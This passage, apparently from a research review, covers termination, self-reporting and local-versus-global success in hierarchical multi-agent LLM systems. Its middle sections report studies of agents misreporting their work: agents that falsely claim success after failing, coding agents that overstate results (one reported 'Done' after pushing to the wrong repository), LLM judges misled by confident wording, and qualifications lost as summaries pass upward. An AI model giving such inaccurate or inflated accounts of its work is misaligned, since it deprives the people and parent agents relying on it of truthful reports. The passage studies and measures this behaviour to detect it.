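In the last step, an exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit. For example, a loop that runs until the model stops requesting tools may never end. A limit on each attempt is also not enough if nothing limits the number of attempts. An agent may have a limit of 20 turns, but an evaluator could return its work any number of times. The missing limit is easy to overlook in a hierarchy, where every child can have a limit while its parent has none.

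IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered these down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the projects searched. The true number of loops is higher, since the researchers found seven more when they reviewed alerts from two other LLM-based methods. They confirmed the loops by reading code, which can show that a run could continue indefinitely but not how often one does.

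The most common kinds were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between several agents (14). Only five fell into the category that includes delegation and evaluator feedback. One of the retry loops is in the planner of a project called LiteRAG. The planner asks an LLM for a plan until it gets one that the program can parse and accept. The code ignores parsing errors and repeats the same request after rejecting a plan, so the planner could keep replanning before any other work begins.

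Hou and colleagues exclude from their definition cases where only the meaning of the work reveals a lack of progress. In the two-module case, IAL-Scan could flag a parent loop that has no limit. If the developer added a limit of 200 rounds, the loop would no longer meet the definition, but the parent could still change the library version 200 times.

### Why some procedures must end

An external limit can stop a loop, but some procedures must end even without one because every step uses up something finite. Robert Floyd suggested in 1967 that this property could be used to prove that a program terminates. *Proving Termination with Multiset Orderings* (Dershowitz and Manna, 1978) extended the method to programs that replace one item with several.

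The proof assigns a value to each state of the program and shows that every step lowers it. The values must come from a well-founded set, meaning an ordered set with no infinite descending sequence. The natural numbers qualify, because a count that starts at 7 can fall at most seven times, but the positive fractions don't, because they can keep halving forever (1, ½, ¼, ⅛, ...). An agent that really does halve the remaining work in every round could therefore work forever without finishing.

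Delegation makes it harder to choose a value, because splitting a task increases the number of open tasks. Dershowitz and Manna use multisets, collections that can contain the same element more than once. One multiset is smaller than another if you can get it from the other by removing at least one element and adding any finite number of new elements, each strictly smaller than one of those removed. They prove that if the elements come from a well-founded set, the finite multisets over it are well-founded too.

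As an example, let each task have a whole-number size. An agent completes a task of size 1 directly and splits any larger task into four tasks that are each one size smaller. A run that starts with one task of size 3 might begin like this:

| Step | Sizes of open tasks | Number of tasks | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Split the 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Split one 2 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 10 |
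| Complete one 1 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 9 |

The multiset gets smaller at every step, which proves that the run will end. The number of tasks and the sum of their sizes can't prove this, because both rise at first. The only 3 disappears and cannot return. The number of 2s can then only fall, and once they are gone, the number of 1s can only fall. The run ends after 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 steps, whatever order the agent chooses.

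For the general proof, Dershowitz and Manna draw a tree in which an element's replacements become its children. They also add a marker below each removed element, so the tree grows even when a step removes an element without replacing it. An endless run would therefore produce an infinite tree. Since each element has only finitely many children, König's lemma implies that this tree would contain an infinite path. But the elements get smaller along every path, and a well-founded set allows no infinite descent, so the run must end.

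*Eureka* states a similar result for recursive splitting. If every task has a whole-number rank and every split creates finitely many children of lower rank, then a path from a root of rank r contains at most r + 1 tasks.

The guarantee can be of little practical use. If tasks started at size 10 and each split created ten children, the run would end only after about 1.1 billion steps. If nothing limits the number of children, no one can calculate the number of steps in advance.

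The argument also covers only steps that lower the measure. Osama and colleagues' puzzle has 16 unknowns with at most four possible values each, so workers can eliminate at most 48 wrong values. If eliminated values never return, the number of rounds with eliminations is finite. But 26 of the 31 rounds in the symbolic run made no progress, and the argument doesn't limit the number of such rounds.

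### One measure for all nodes

The argument needs one ordering that applies to the whole tree. If each node decides for itself what "smaller" means, the decisions can form a circle. Suppose three coding tasks have these estimates:

| Task | Hours | Files to change | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the login failure | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Rewrite the session module | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Investigate the token store | 7 | 1 | 3 |

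A node assigned to fix a login failure delegates work on the session module because it needs fewer hours. The next node compares tasks by the number of files involved and delegates work on the token store, which involves fewer. The third node compares tasks by the number of open questions. Its own investigation has three, so it delegates "fix the login failure", which has only one. Each node has delegated a task that is smaller by its own criterion, but the last delegated task is the same as the original.

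This circle cannot occur if every delegation is judged by the same column. In hours, for example, the token store is larger than the session module, so the second delegation would break the rule. The estimates must also stay consistent, because a model that estimates the login failure at six hours near the root and three hours further down could complete a circle with just one criterion.

Ehrlich and Blackman require each sub-agent to name the work it keeps. The lack of a shared scale also weakens this rule, because each sub-agent describes that work in its own words.

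Some systems do have a common measure. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) presents a method for processing long texts in which a program splits the text into a fixed number of equal parts, then keeps splitting the parts the same way until each is short enough for one model call. With four parts per split and a threshold of 8,000 tokens, a 100,000-token text becomes four parts of 25,000 tokens and then 16 of 6,250. The program measures length directly, so no model has to judge which task is smaller. Length would be a poor measure for the login failure, because a short bug report can describe weeks of work.

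A shared measure can make it safe for several workers to change the same object. Dershowitz and Manna give the example of a row of red, white and blue marbles to be sorted into that order from left to right. Three rules swap neighbouring marbles: white-red becomes red-white, blue-red becomes red-blue, and blue-white becomes white-blue. The measure is the number of pairs in the wrong order, including pairs that are not neighbours.

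The row blue, red, white, red, blue has four such pairs. Each swap corrects exactly one pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so any sequence of permitted swaps sorts the row in four moves. Three agents taking turns, each knowing only one rule, would still finish. A fourth agent that changes red-white back to white-red could keep undoing another agent's swap forever, just as the children in the two-module case undo each other's change of version.

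In that case, the open problem is X, then Y, then X again. The measure cannot fall each time, because Y would have to be smaller than X and X smaller than Y. More generally, no measure of the program's state can fall in every round if that state repeats every second round. Only a limit on the rounds or a different choice of subtasks can end the loop.

### Ending without succeeding

Proving that the marbles end up in order takes two separate arguments. The first is that the swaps must end, because each one lowers the measure. The second is that when no rule applies, no two neighbouring marbles are in the wrong order, so the whole row is in order. A hierarchy of agents reaches the corresponding final state when it has no open subtasks. The root task is then complete only if the decomposition was sound and the finished work stayed intact.

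A limit on steps guarantees even less. *λ_A* (2026), which defines a formal language for combining LLM agents, proves that an agent limited to n steps stops within n iterations, whether or not it signals that it has finished. This makes the maximum cost of a run predictable, such as $0.20 for 20 steps at $0.01 each.

The proof assumes that every model call and tool call also ends. In a hierarchy, a tool call may start a child agent with its own 20 steps. If every step in the top two levels does this, a three-level hierarchy can take up to 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 steps, which would cost $84.20. The run still ends, but it may spend the full amount repeating the same two edits.

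*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) makes a similar distinction for loops in which agents repeatedly revise and criticise a draft. It proves that the loop ends within a maximum number of rounds, because a counter rises by one each round. It drops a stronger claim of convergence and treats shrinking changes between successive drafts as a conjecture to test.

### Tying the base case to the available tools

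For most tasks, nobody has a measure as simple as text length. A more practical way to limit splitting is to stop when the available tools can do the work. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TaReD*, built this into a recursive agent for AppWorld, a simulated environment with 457 tools from nine applications. They arranged the tools in a tree with 137 categories, from broad areas such as shopping down to single operations. For each task, the agent does the following:

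1. It searches the tree for tools that could help.
2. If it judges the available capabilities insufficient, it returns "insufficient".
3. If a short series of tool calls would complete the task, it makes those calls.
4. Otherwise, it splits the task into at least two ordered subtasks and applies the same procedure to each.

Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a request to read a project deadline from an email and add it to Todoist, a to-do application. The agent splits the request into reading the email and creating the entry. Both subtasks match available tools, so the splitting stops. A subtask such as "compare methods for setting criteria" has no matching tool in AppWorld, and the procedure lets the agent return it as impossible instead of planning further.

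TaReD has no proof that task splitting ends, because the model decides whether the tools are sufficient and whether a task is simple enough. Depth in the tool tree could provide a common measure of progress and guarantee an end if every child agent had to work lower in the tree than its parent. But TaReD lets an agent search other branches when its own lacks a necessary tool, which is useful in practice but removes that guarantee. In the experiments, limits of 100 steps and 600 seconds per task ensured that every run ended.

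With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, TaReD completed 69.3% of a set of AppWorld's hardest tasks. ADaPT, which splits a task only after trying it, completed 46.7%. ReAct, a single agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, completed 51.3%.

The recursion alone does not explain this gain. When Mao and colleagues gave TaReD a flat list of tools that a model had selected in advance, as the other methods had, it also completed 51.3%. It completed only 52.0% when shown short descriptions of all 457 tools, 58.7% when it could look up missing tools during the run, and 69.3% with the tree.

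Knowledge of the tools matters a great deal, but the experiment doesn't separate two possible reasons. The tree may help the agent find the right tool, or split the task in the right places. Mao and colleagues found strong evidence that the preselected list lacked a necessary tool in 12% of tasks, which supports the first reason. They did not measure how often any of the methods kept splitting tasks without making progress.

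A base case of this kind also doesn't stop the two-module loop. Each child only has to edit one line and run some tests, which its tools allow, so neither splits its subtask. The loop continues because the parent keeps assigning subtasks that its children can complete.

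## How sub-agents judge and report their own success

Each sub-agent decides when it has finished, so its parent depends on it to judge its own work well and report the result accurately.

### What a node knows when it stops

A child can judge only what its subtask covers. In the two-module case, the child assigned to module X never runs module Y's tests, so it correctly judges that its subtask is done but cannot judge whether the root task is.

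Many systems can treat an agent as finished even if it never claimed to be. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 use a signal from the model to decide whether a run continues. Some stop when the model produces a fixed phrase or calls a special "finish" tool. Others stop as soon as the model replies without calling a tool. In OpenHands, a coding system whose source code they read separately, such a reply sets the status to "finished", although the software also has a status for agents that are stuck. An agent that stops to explain a problem can therefore look the same as one that has completed its task.

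A report can also be wrong about timing. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compares completion reports with later observations of the system. In one test condition, where the system had 30 seconds to reach a required state, agents wrote 21 false completion reports. In five of these, the system reached the state, but after the deadline.

The paper also counts an accepted report as false if later observations contradict it, much like Tate's holding period. By that standard, the report "all tests of module X pass" would become false one round later, when the next child lowers the library version.

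### What a parent can verify

The parent can check whether the child's report answers the subtask and whether it contradicts anything else the parent knows. But the parent can't tell from the report whether the tests passed. To find out, it has to rerun them or look at the files, database or test output that the child describes.

Some parent agents cannot check their sub-agents' claims directly. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, the agent that assigns the work can create tasks, wait for results and read a shared message board, but it has no tool for retrieving sources. If it doubts a claim, it can assign another agent to check it, but it then has to rely on that agent's report.

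In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the agent that manages a subtask collects its workers' reports and passes on a summary, a verdict of "resolved" or "unresolved", and references to the evidence. If it reaches a limit before finishing, it also lists the remaining gaps. The verdict still rests on the workers' reports, so the references help only if someone uses them to check the evidence.

### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

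*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing. The study examined individual agents rather than hierarchies, but their closing messages resemble the reports a sub-agent sends to its parent.

The first of its two benchmarks, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program determines whether a run succeeded by comparing the final state of the simulated environment with the correct one. Of 9,876 recorded runs by eight model families, 1,730 had failed. Advani sorted these failures by searching their closing messages for certain phrases. For example, "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and "I'm unable to" as an honest admission of failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. In a sample of 200, human reviewers agreed with 91.5%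 of the labels.

The other benchmark was AppWorld, the simulated environment that Mao and colleagues used for TaReD. AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. Automated tests of the environment determined whether they had succeeded. Advani left out all runs that ended without a status and two agent designs that always write "success".

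| | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs examined | 1,730 | 1,879 |
| Failed runs that claimed success | 616 (35.6%) | 1,425 (75.8%) |
| Lowest share for a model | 13% (GPT-5.2) | 67% (Llama 3) |
| Highest share for a model | 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) | 89% (DeepSeekCoder) |

The share ranges from 13% to 89% across models, but the two ends come from different tasks and different generations of models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest share on tau2-bench even though its developers trained it to reason at length. Advani found that its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

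These percentages are shares of failed runs, but a parent agent needs to know what share of the success reports it receives are false. Advani's counts allow a rough estimate. On tau2-bench, 8,146 runs succeeded, so if all of them ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all success claims were false. On AppWorld, the two remaining agent designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false. The AppWorld agents used older models, such as GPT-4o, and failed much more often. A success report is therefore less reliable when the subtask is hard for the agent, even if the agent is just as honest about its failures.

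The tau2-bench labels may also mix false claims of success with truthful reports of partial work, because the program scores the whole task while the closing message may describe only part of it. If a customer asks for a flight cancellation and a refund, and the agent only cancels the flight and truthfully says so, the phrase search would label the run a false success. The human reviewers saw the whole run, which should limit such errors but may not eliminate them.

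False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. The gap fits the idea that an outside check discourages false claims, but Advani does not treat it as proof because the telecom tasks had only 15 false successes and may differ from the others in other ways.

### Why LLM judges are misled

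A parent or a monitoring system could ask another LLM to read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five prompts on tau2-bench and measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best result, 0.64, when it read the record without the closing message. It scored only 0.63 even when it received the full task specification, including the actions expected of the agent.

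Confident wording seems to explain much of this. Advani also had the judges compare false successes with honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a judge that ignored the wording would score about 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually rated the honest failure as worse. A parent with the same bias would trust a child that falsely claims success more than one that admits failure.

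Advani reports that judges fail on AppWorld too, with a best AUROC of 0.54. However, that test used 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The agent had not completed its task in any of them, so even a perfect judge of task completion would score about 0.5. Only the lower scores are informative. Sonnet's fell to 0.27 with one prompt, which again means it rated false successes as more complete than honest failures.

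### What simpler classifiers achieved

Advani then trained simple classifiers to detect false success from the counts of words and word pairs in a record. On tau2-bench tasks outside the training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for an LLM judge.

Advani's practical comparison assumes that people review the 10% of runs with the highest scores. The classifier would find 72% of false successes this way, and the best judge only 13%. But these figures come from test sets with very different shares of false successes. To estimate that share, multiply the proportion of runs reviewed by the proportion of reviewed runs that were false successes, then divide by the proportion of all false successes found:

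- Classifier: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 7%
- Judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 ≈ 45%

If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that reviews 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still looks better than the judge on that measure, but the gap is much smaller than it appears from the 72% and 13% figures.

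Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms. The classifier also relies on domain-specific vocabulary, and its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse.

On AppWorld, a classifier that used only the sequence of tool calls reached 0.95. Agents that falsely claimed success had often read a lot of data without changing anything. But this classifier, like the judges, only had to separate false successes from honest failures, which a parent can already do by reading the agent's reported status. The parent needs to separate false successes from real ones, and the AppWorld result does not show that the classifier can do this.

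### Unfaithful reports by coding agents

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports from real software projects. They used SWE-chat, a collection of recorded conversations between developers and coding agents, and looked for cases where a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 such claims:

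| Category | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as a wrong count | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence attributed to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories.

The 69.3% is a share of admitted errors, not of all reports. It may be too high even for errors, because developers probably notice a broken feature sooner than a faulty explanation. Yang and colleagues annotated a separate random sample of 435 reports to find out how common unfaithful claims are. At least 162 (37.2%) contained an unfaithful claim, which could be as minor as a wrong count.

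In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the pull request used a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to the main repository, so the pull request still showed conflicts when the developer looked. The tests missed the error because they didn't check where the code was pushed.

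In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user it should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have said that the test with the simulated client succeeded but that startup in the real application still needed checking. A parent agent given this report would know what to test next.

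They also built FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when it received the same material and a simple request to look for unfaithful claims.

So LLM judges can do better than they did in Advani's tests. FaithDetector used a newer model, examined one claim at a time and worked on different tasks, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences. Its scores may also be somewhat too high because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the detector may share errors with their annotations.

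A parent can use this method only if it has the child's record, which a parent in Hermes Agent does not receive.

### When the report is missing

Agents' reports can be wrong in ways other than claiming false success. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the telecom tasks of tau2-bench that required agents to end every message to the customer with a tag marking the current stage as gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They derived the correct tag from the state of the environment.

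Of 11 models tested on the full set of tasks, four included the stage tag in at most about 10% of their messages. The others usually included it but often named the wrong stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 named the right stage at least 90% of the time before acting and 87% to 89% of the time after completion, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. For the five models that were least accurate mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage the agent had already passed, and 10% to 18% marked completion too early.

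The newest models had the opposite weakness. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time after the task was complete. (Wang and colleagues first had to remove extra formatting around its replies.) Whenever it was wrong, it named an earlier stage. Its correct completion tags all came after the customer had written something like "fixed" or "thanks", so it may have been waiting for confirmation.

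In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such errors. Eight models attempted 12 scripted two-step tasks six times each under several stopping rules, making 576 runs per rule. Under one rule, the software ended the run when a reply lacked the tag or the tag said "completed". Missing tags stopped 22.7% of runs before the task was done, while premature claims of completion stopped only 1.6%.

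| What controls the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The model's stage tag | 40.8% |
| No tag; a reply without a tool call returns the turn to the user | 53.8% |
| The software's own record of progress, without permission to use default values | 40.8% |
| The software's own record of progress, with permission to use default values | 81.1% |

In the last two rows, the software checked whether both steps were complete and prompted the model to continue if they were not. This eliminated both kinds of wrong stop, but completion rose only when the software also allowed the model to fill in missing details with default values. Without this permission, the model often went back to a user who had nothing to add. The user's messages in the first two rows already gave this permission, so 81.1% is the fairer figure to compare with those rows. The instructions also differed in other ways, however,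 and Wang and colleagues do not attribute the whole gain to the software's record.

A replay of 336 recorded runs compares the two rules more cleanly because the model's actions are the same under both. When the model's tag controlled the run, 114 runs ended correctly, 62 stopped because of a missing tag and eight stopped because of a premature claim. When the software's record controlled it, 164 ended correctly. So 50 of the 70 runs that the tag rule stopped too early would have ended correctly.

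### Is overclaiming the main fault?

Overclaiming was not the main reason runs failed in these experiments. However, this result depends heavily on a strict rule that ended a run after one missing tag, and two of the eight models accounted for 110 of the 131 runs that ended this way.

A missing report is easier to deal with than a false one, because the software can detect that it is missing and ask for it. Wang and colleagues tried this on replies without a tag. The models named the correct stage in 98% of 2,654 requests, although the correct answer was always that they still needed information. In a different set of cases, models had reported completion while work remained. The researchers asked again 820 times, and the models repeated the false claim every time. A parent agent may therefore recover a missing report by asking, but it can't rely on this to correct a false one.

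If a child finishes but reports that work remains, the parent may assign the same work again. This wastes a run and, at worst, the second child changes a result that was already correct. A parent that guards only against overclaiming, for example by demanding more proof before it accepts a success report, could make this problem more common.

### How a false report travels upward

When a parent agent finishes its task, it writes a report to the agent above it, based partly on what its children wrote. Yang and colleagues describe a case where this process turned a possibility into a fact. An audio application produced no sound, and an agent delegated an assessment of the problem. The assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated that this component carried no audio and caused the silence, although no test had isolated it as the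 cause.

This is a single case. Yang and colleagues leave studying the summaries that sub-agents write for their parent agents to future work, so their study does not show how often this happens in a hierarchy.

Ordinary shortening can remove a qualification from a sub-agent's report. Suppose a sub-agent building the payment form for a booking system reports that payments work with a simulated bank but that it has not tried a real one. Its parent has four other reports to summarise and writes "payment form finished and tested". The next agent writes "payments work". The root then has no reason to test the form with a real bank. If each summary had an independent 80% chance of keeping such a qualification, the qualification would survive three summaries only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

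If a sub-agent's report is false, each agent above it can accurately summarise what it received and still pass on the false claim. A check that compares a parent's report only with its children's reports would miss the error. To catch it, someone has to compare the original claim with the files or test results, and the source of the claim becomes harder to find with each level it passes through.

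Evidence references like those in HTN-Orchestrate would shorten this search if every summary kept them. Without them, the root would have to request the source from its child, which would have to request it from its own child, and some of these agents may no longer be running.

### True reports about work that does not help

The sub-agents' success reports are true both in the two-module loop and in the work on a module that the program never loads. More honest reporting would therefore not prevent either failure, and a perfect detector of false reports would accept all the reports.

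More complete reports could help with the loop, because the parent could recognise the conflict if each child mentioned its change to the library version. But a child can omit that change without being dishonest, so requiring each child to list every change to shared files would help more here than training it to avoid false claims. This requirement would not help with the unused module, where the list would be accurate but the work would still be useless.

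An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that models sometimes report on only their own part when asked about the whole task. The models had completed the first of two steps. In one version, they still had the tool for the second step and were responsible for it. In the other, the researchers removed the tool and said another system would handle that step. The share of replies falsely reporting that the task was complete was 6.2% in the first version and 64.4% in the second.

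These reports were false because the instructions defined "completed" as the end of the whole task. But Wang and colleagues point out that a model may have used the word to report that it had nothing left to do, which was true. Child agents in a hierarchy are routinely in this position, since other agents are responsible for the rest of the root task. A parent agent therefore needs reports that specify whether "completed" refers to the child's subtask or the root task.

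## How far subtask success and whole-task success differ in tested systems

Many studies report that agents do well on parts of a task but badly on the whole. Few of these studies can show that an agent stalled, because that also depends on what happened during the run.

### What a study has to record

To show a stall, researchers need three records from each run:

- The outcome of each subtask, verified by someone or something other than the sub-agent that did the work. Without this, a flawed decomposition looks the same as a false report.
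- The outcome of the root task, verified by a test of the root task itself.
- Whether the run continued after the subtasks succeeded, and whether the root task advanced in that time. A run that finishes its subtasks and then stops with a broken program has failed, but it hasn't stalled.

In the two-module case, these records would show that four subtasks passed their tests, that the program failed after each one, and that the parent then assigned a fifth. A single test at the end cannot distinguish a run that stopped making progress after ten minutes from one that progressed slowly until its budget ran out.

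The choice of tasks matters too, since interference requires parts that affect each other. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 50 random tasks from each of three popular benchmarks. Tasks involving a single piece of work or mainly serial work made up 98% of the sample from GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 98% from SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and 74% from Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work). A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that separate pieces of work fit together.

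### Web agents that received a correct plan

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, scored planning, execution and replanning separately. They used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. Each run had up to five stages:

1. A model writes a list of subgoals.
2. The same model tries to achieve each subgoal by clicking, typing, searching or opening links.
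3. After each subgoal, an LLM judge reads the web page and the list of actions and decides whether the subgoal's intended effects are present. This is the postcondition check.
4. If a subgoal keeps failing, the model may revise the plan once. It can continue from the last subgoal it achieved or start again.
5. Another LLM judge decides whether the whole task is complete.

To test execution alone, the researchers replaced each model's plan with a human one, based on steps that experts had marked as essential. With these plans, gpt-5-nano achieved every subgoal in 38.5% of tasks and completed the whole task in 36.4%. The success rate with the human plans was 29.2% for claude-haiku-4.5 and 17.3% for gemini-flash-2.5. All three are small models from 2025.

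So most of the failures came from execution. The human plans had only about three subgoals each, but a moderate error rate per subgoal still compounds into a high one for the whole plan. If every plan had exactly three subgoals and each succeeded independently at the same rate, a 38.5% chance of achieving all three would imply a success rate of about 73% per subgoal.

The small difference between 38.5% and 36.4% is evidence against a large gap between subtask and whole-task success, at least when people write the plan. The evidence is weak because the two rates may come from partly different runs, and because gpt-5-nano judged both, including for its own runs. When the researchers checked 50 verdicts of each kind by hand, they agreed with 82% of the postcondition checks and 86% of the final verdicts. Errors of that size could easily hide or create a gap of two points.

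In most execution failures, the agent did not make even local progress. About 34% of gpt-5-nano's actions left the page unchanged, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to a link led to a page that did not exist. In one case, the subgoal was to filter products by the "Safety department", but the agent clicked a "Safety" button that opened a page about the company's safety practices.

The plans gpt-5-nano wrote in ordinary language averaged 5.5 subgoals, compared with three in the human plans. They omitted only 4.2% of the human steps, but 29.4% of their own steps matched no human step. In terms of the root distance V, omissions leave a requirement uncovered, while some of the extra steps may have zero weight.

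The researchers also asked for plans in PDDL, a formal planning language in which each action has preconditions and effects. This reduced the share of extra steps to 15.4%, and the agent did only slightly worse with these plans than with the human ones.

One round of replanning substantially improved gpt-5-nano's results, but gemini-flash-2.5 gained little. The revised plans were less similar to the human ones. In PDDL, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of that rise may be because the model was instructed to list only the remaining steps if it continued an old plan, so steps it had already finished could count as missing.

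By the standard above, the study has verdicts on both the subgoals and the root task, although LLMs made them. But each run ended after at most one revision, so the study can't show whether these agents would have kept replanning without progress.

### Linked tasks in MAC-Bench

Chen and colleagues built 48 tasks whose parts depend on each other, half in business operations and half in software. In one task, each of 48 households needs a suitable flat, a settled account, an appointment to collect the keys and a handover pack. Changing a household's flat can change the fee, the place of collection and the officer in charge.

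The tasks have between three and ten substantial parts, with a median of five. In 47 of them, at least one part has to combine the results of two or more others. In 21, separate parts compete for the same resource or change the same data.

Programs score the final records or software in two ways. The progress score is the average share of a task's goals that the system achieved. The resolved rate is the share of tasks in which the system achieved every goal and left protected data and existing functions intact.

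Chen and colleagues tested the scoring by taking correct solutions to 12 tasks and damaging something that each task required the agent to preserve. In seven of the 12, the progress score stayed at 100%, although the task no longer counted as resolved. Any system that measures progress by counting finished goals could have the same flaw.

They then tested a single agent and four multi-agent systems:

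- AOrchestra has a coordinator that delegates to one new worker at a time.
- Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a record of progress and replans when the work seems stuck.
- Meta-Team has a fixed team whose members keep separate histories.
- Superagent sends requests to workers, which can create sub-agents of their own.

| System | GPT-6 Luna: progress score | GPT-6 Luna: tasks resolved | DeepSeek-Flash: progress score | DeepSeek-Flash: tasks resolved |
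|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.74% | 2 of 48 | 21.88% | 3 of 48 |
| Meta-Team | 22.63% | 3 of 48 | 23.88% | 2 of 48 |
| Superagent | 9.66% | 1 of 48 | 7.72% | 0 of 48 |
| Magentic-One | 6.50% | 0 of 48 | 7.59% | 0 of 48 |
| AOrchestra | 5.37% | 0 of 48 | 5.95% | 0 of 48 |

The difference between the two scores does not measure the gap between local and global success, for two reasons. First, some goals already require agreement between parts. For example, the handover goal fails if the handover pack names a different flat from the one allocated. Second, most of the work was not done. With DeepSeek-Flash, Meta-Team resolved two tasks and achieved only about 21% of the goals in the other 46.

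Delegation can't be the only cause either, because the single agent also resolved very few tasks. With DeepSeek-Flash, Meta-Team's progress score was 2.0 points higher than the single agent's (95% interval −6.1 to 10.1), so it is unclear whether the team helped. Both models ran with their reasoning mode switched off and attempted each task once per system, so the scores probably understate what they can do.

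### Outputs that exist but do not agree

Chen and colleagues made a more direct measurement on nine of the business tasks by comparing pairs of records that have to agree. In Meta-Team's runs with DeepSeek-Flash, 35.6% of the pairs agreed, 8.9% disagreed, and 55.6% were missing at least one record. Where both records existed, roughly one pair in five disagreed.

In six cases across all the systems, both sets of records were complete and different agents had written them. These cases are the closest the study comes to comparing separate outputs with a joint result:

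| System | Records that have to agree | Pairs | Disagreed when first complete | Disagreed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOrchestra | Radio: usage rights and transcripts | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| AOrchestra | Market: eligibility and handover | 84 | 72 | 72 |
| AOrchestra | Market: pitch allocations and inspections | 48 | 39 | 39 |
| Meta-Team | Radio: schedule and staffing | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Meta-Team | Conservation: schedule and staffing | 32 | 0 | 0 |
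| Meta-Team | Volunteers: training bookings and calendar | 20 | 11 | 6 |

At the end, 153 of the 220 pairs disagreed. The pairs come from only four tasks and two systems, so this is not a general failure rate. Separate workers can produce matching records, as they did in the conservation task under a shared coordinator.

The volunteer task shows that workers can produce every deliverable and still get the whole task wrong. One worker booked 20 volunteers onto training sessions, and another entered the sessions in a calendar. At first, the booked dates differed from the calendar for 11 volunteers. The first worker then corrected the dates for five volunteers who could attend only in the second week.

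The other six could attend in either week, but each was booked into one session and had a different one in the calendar. Checking the bookings or the calendar alone would find nothing wrong. Only comparing the two would reveal that these six people might turn up on the wrong day.

A run on a software task comes closer to a stall. Two Meta-Team agents had to restore a program that builds Python packages. One was responsible for the command-line interface, and the other for the isolated environment in which the builds run. An early test revealed that the function for creating this environment did not exist yet, but the first agent went on to write an interface that called it. The run then continued as follows:

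| Time (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:03 | The agent finishes writing the interface |
| 5:06 | Its 3 local tests pass |
| 5:25 | A broader test run has 29 failures and 14 passes, with an error from the missing function |
| 5:39 | The agent changes how the interface chooses its output folder |
| 5:42 | All 13 tests of the interface's arguments pass |

The change to the output folder was local progress because it made more of the interface's tests pass, but the missing function still prevented isolated builds. The isolated environment and the interface both failed their final checks, and the task remained unresolved with three of its five goals achieved.

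These excerpts cover less than a minute, so they show how a stall could begin but not how long one lasts. Across the whole benchmark, 197 of the 240 runs with DeepSeek-Flash ended because they reached the token limit, which was 5, 10 or 15 million tokens depending on the task. Some of these runs may have stalled, and others may have been making slow progress. The data can't distinguish these cases because Chen and colleagues scored the goals only at the end and did not count the agents' own success reports.

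Another 29 runs ended normally. Because only five of the 240 runs resolved their task, at least 24 of these 29 must have stopped with the task unfinished. So agents in this benchmark also gave up or finished too early, and a remedy for stalls would not fix that.

### Meeting constraints one at a time

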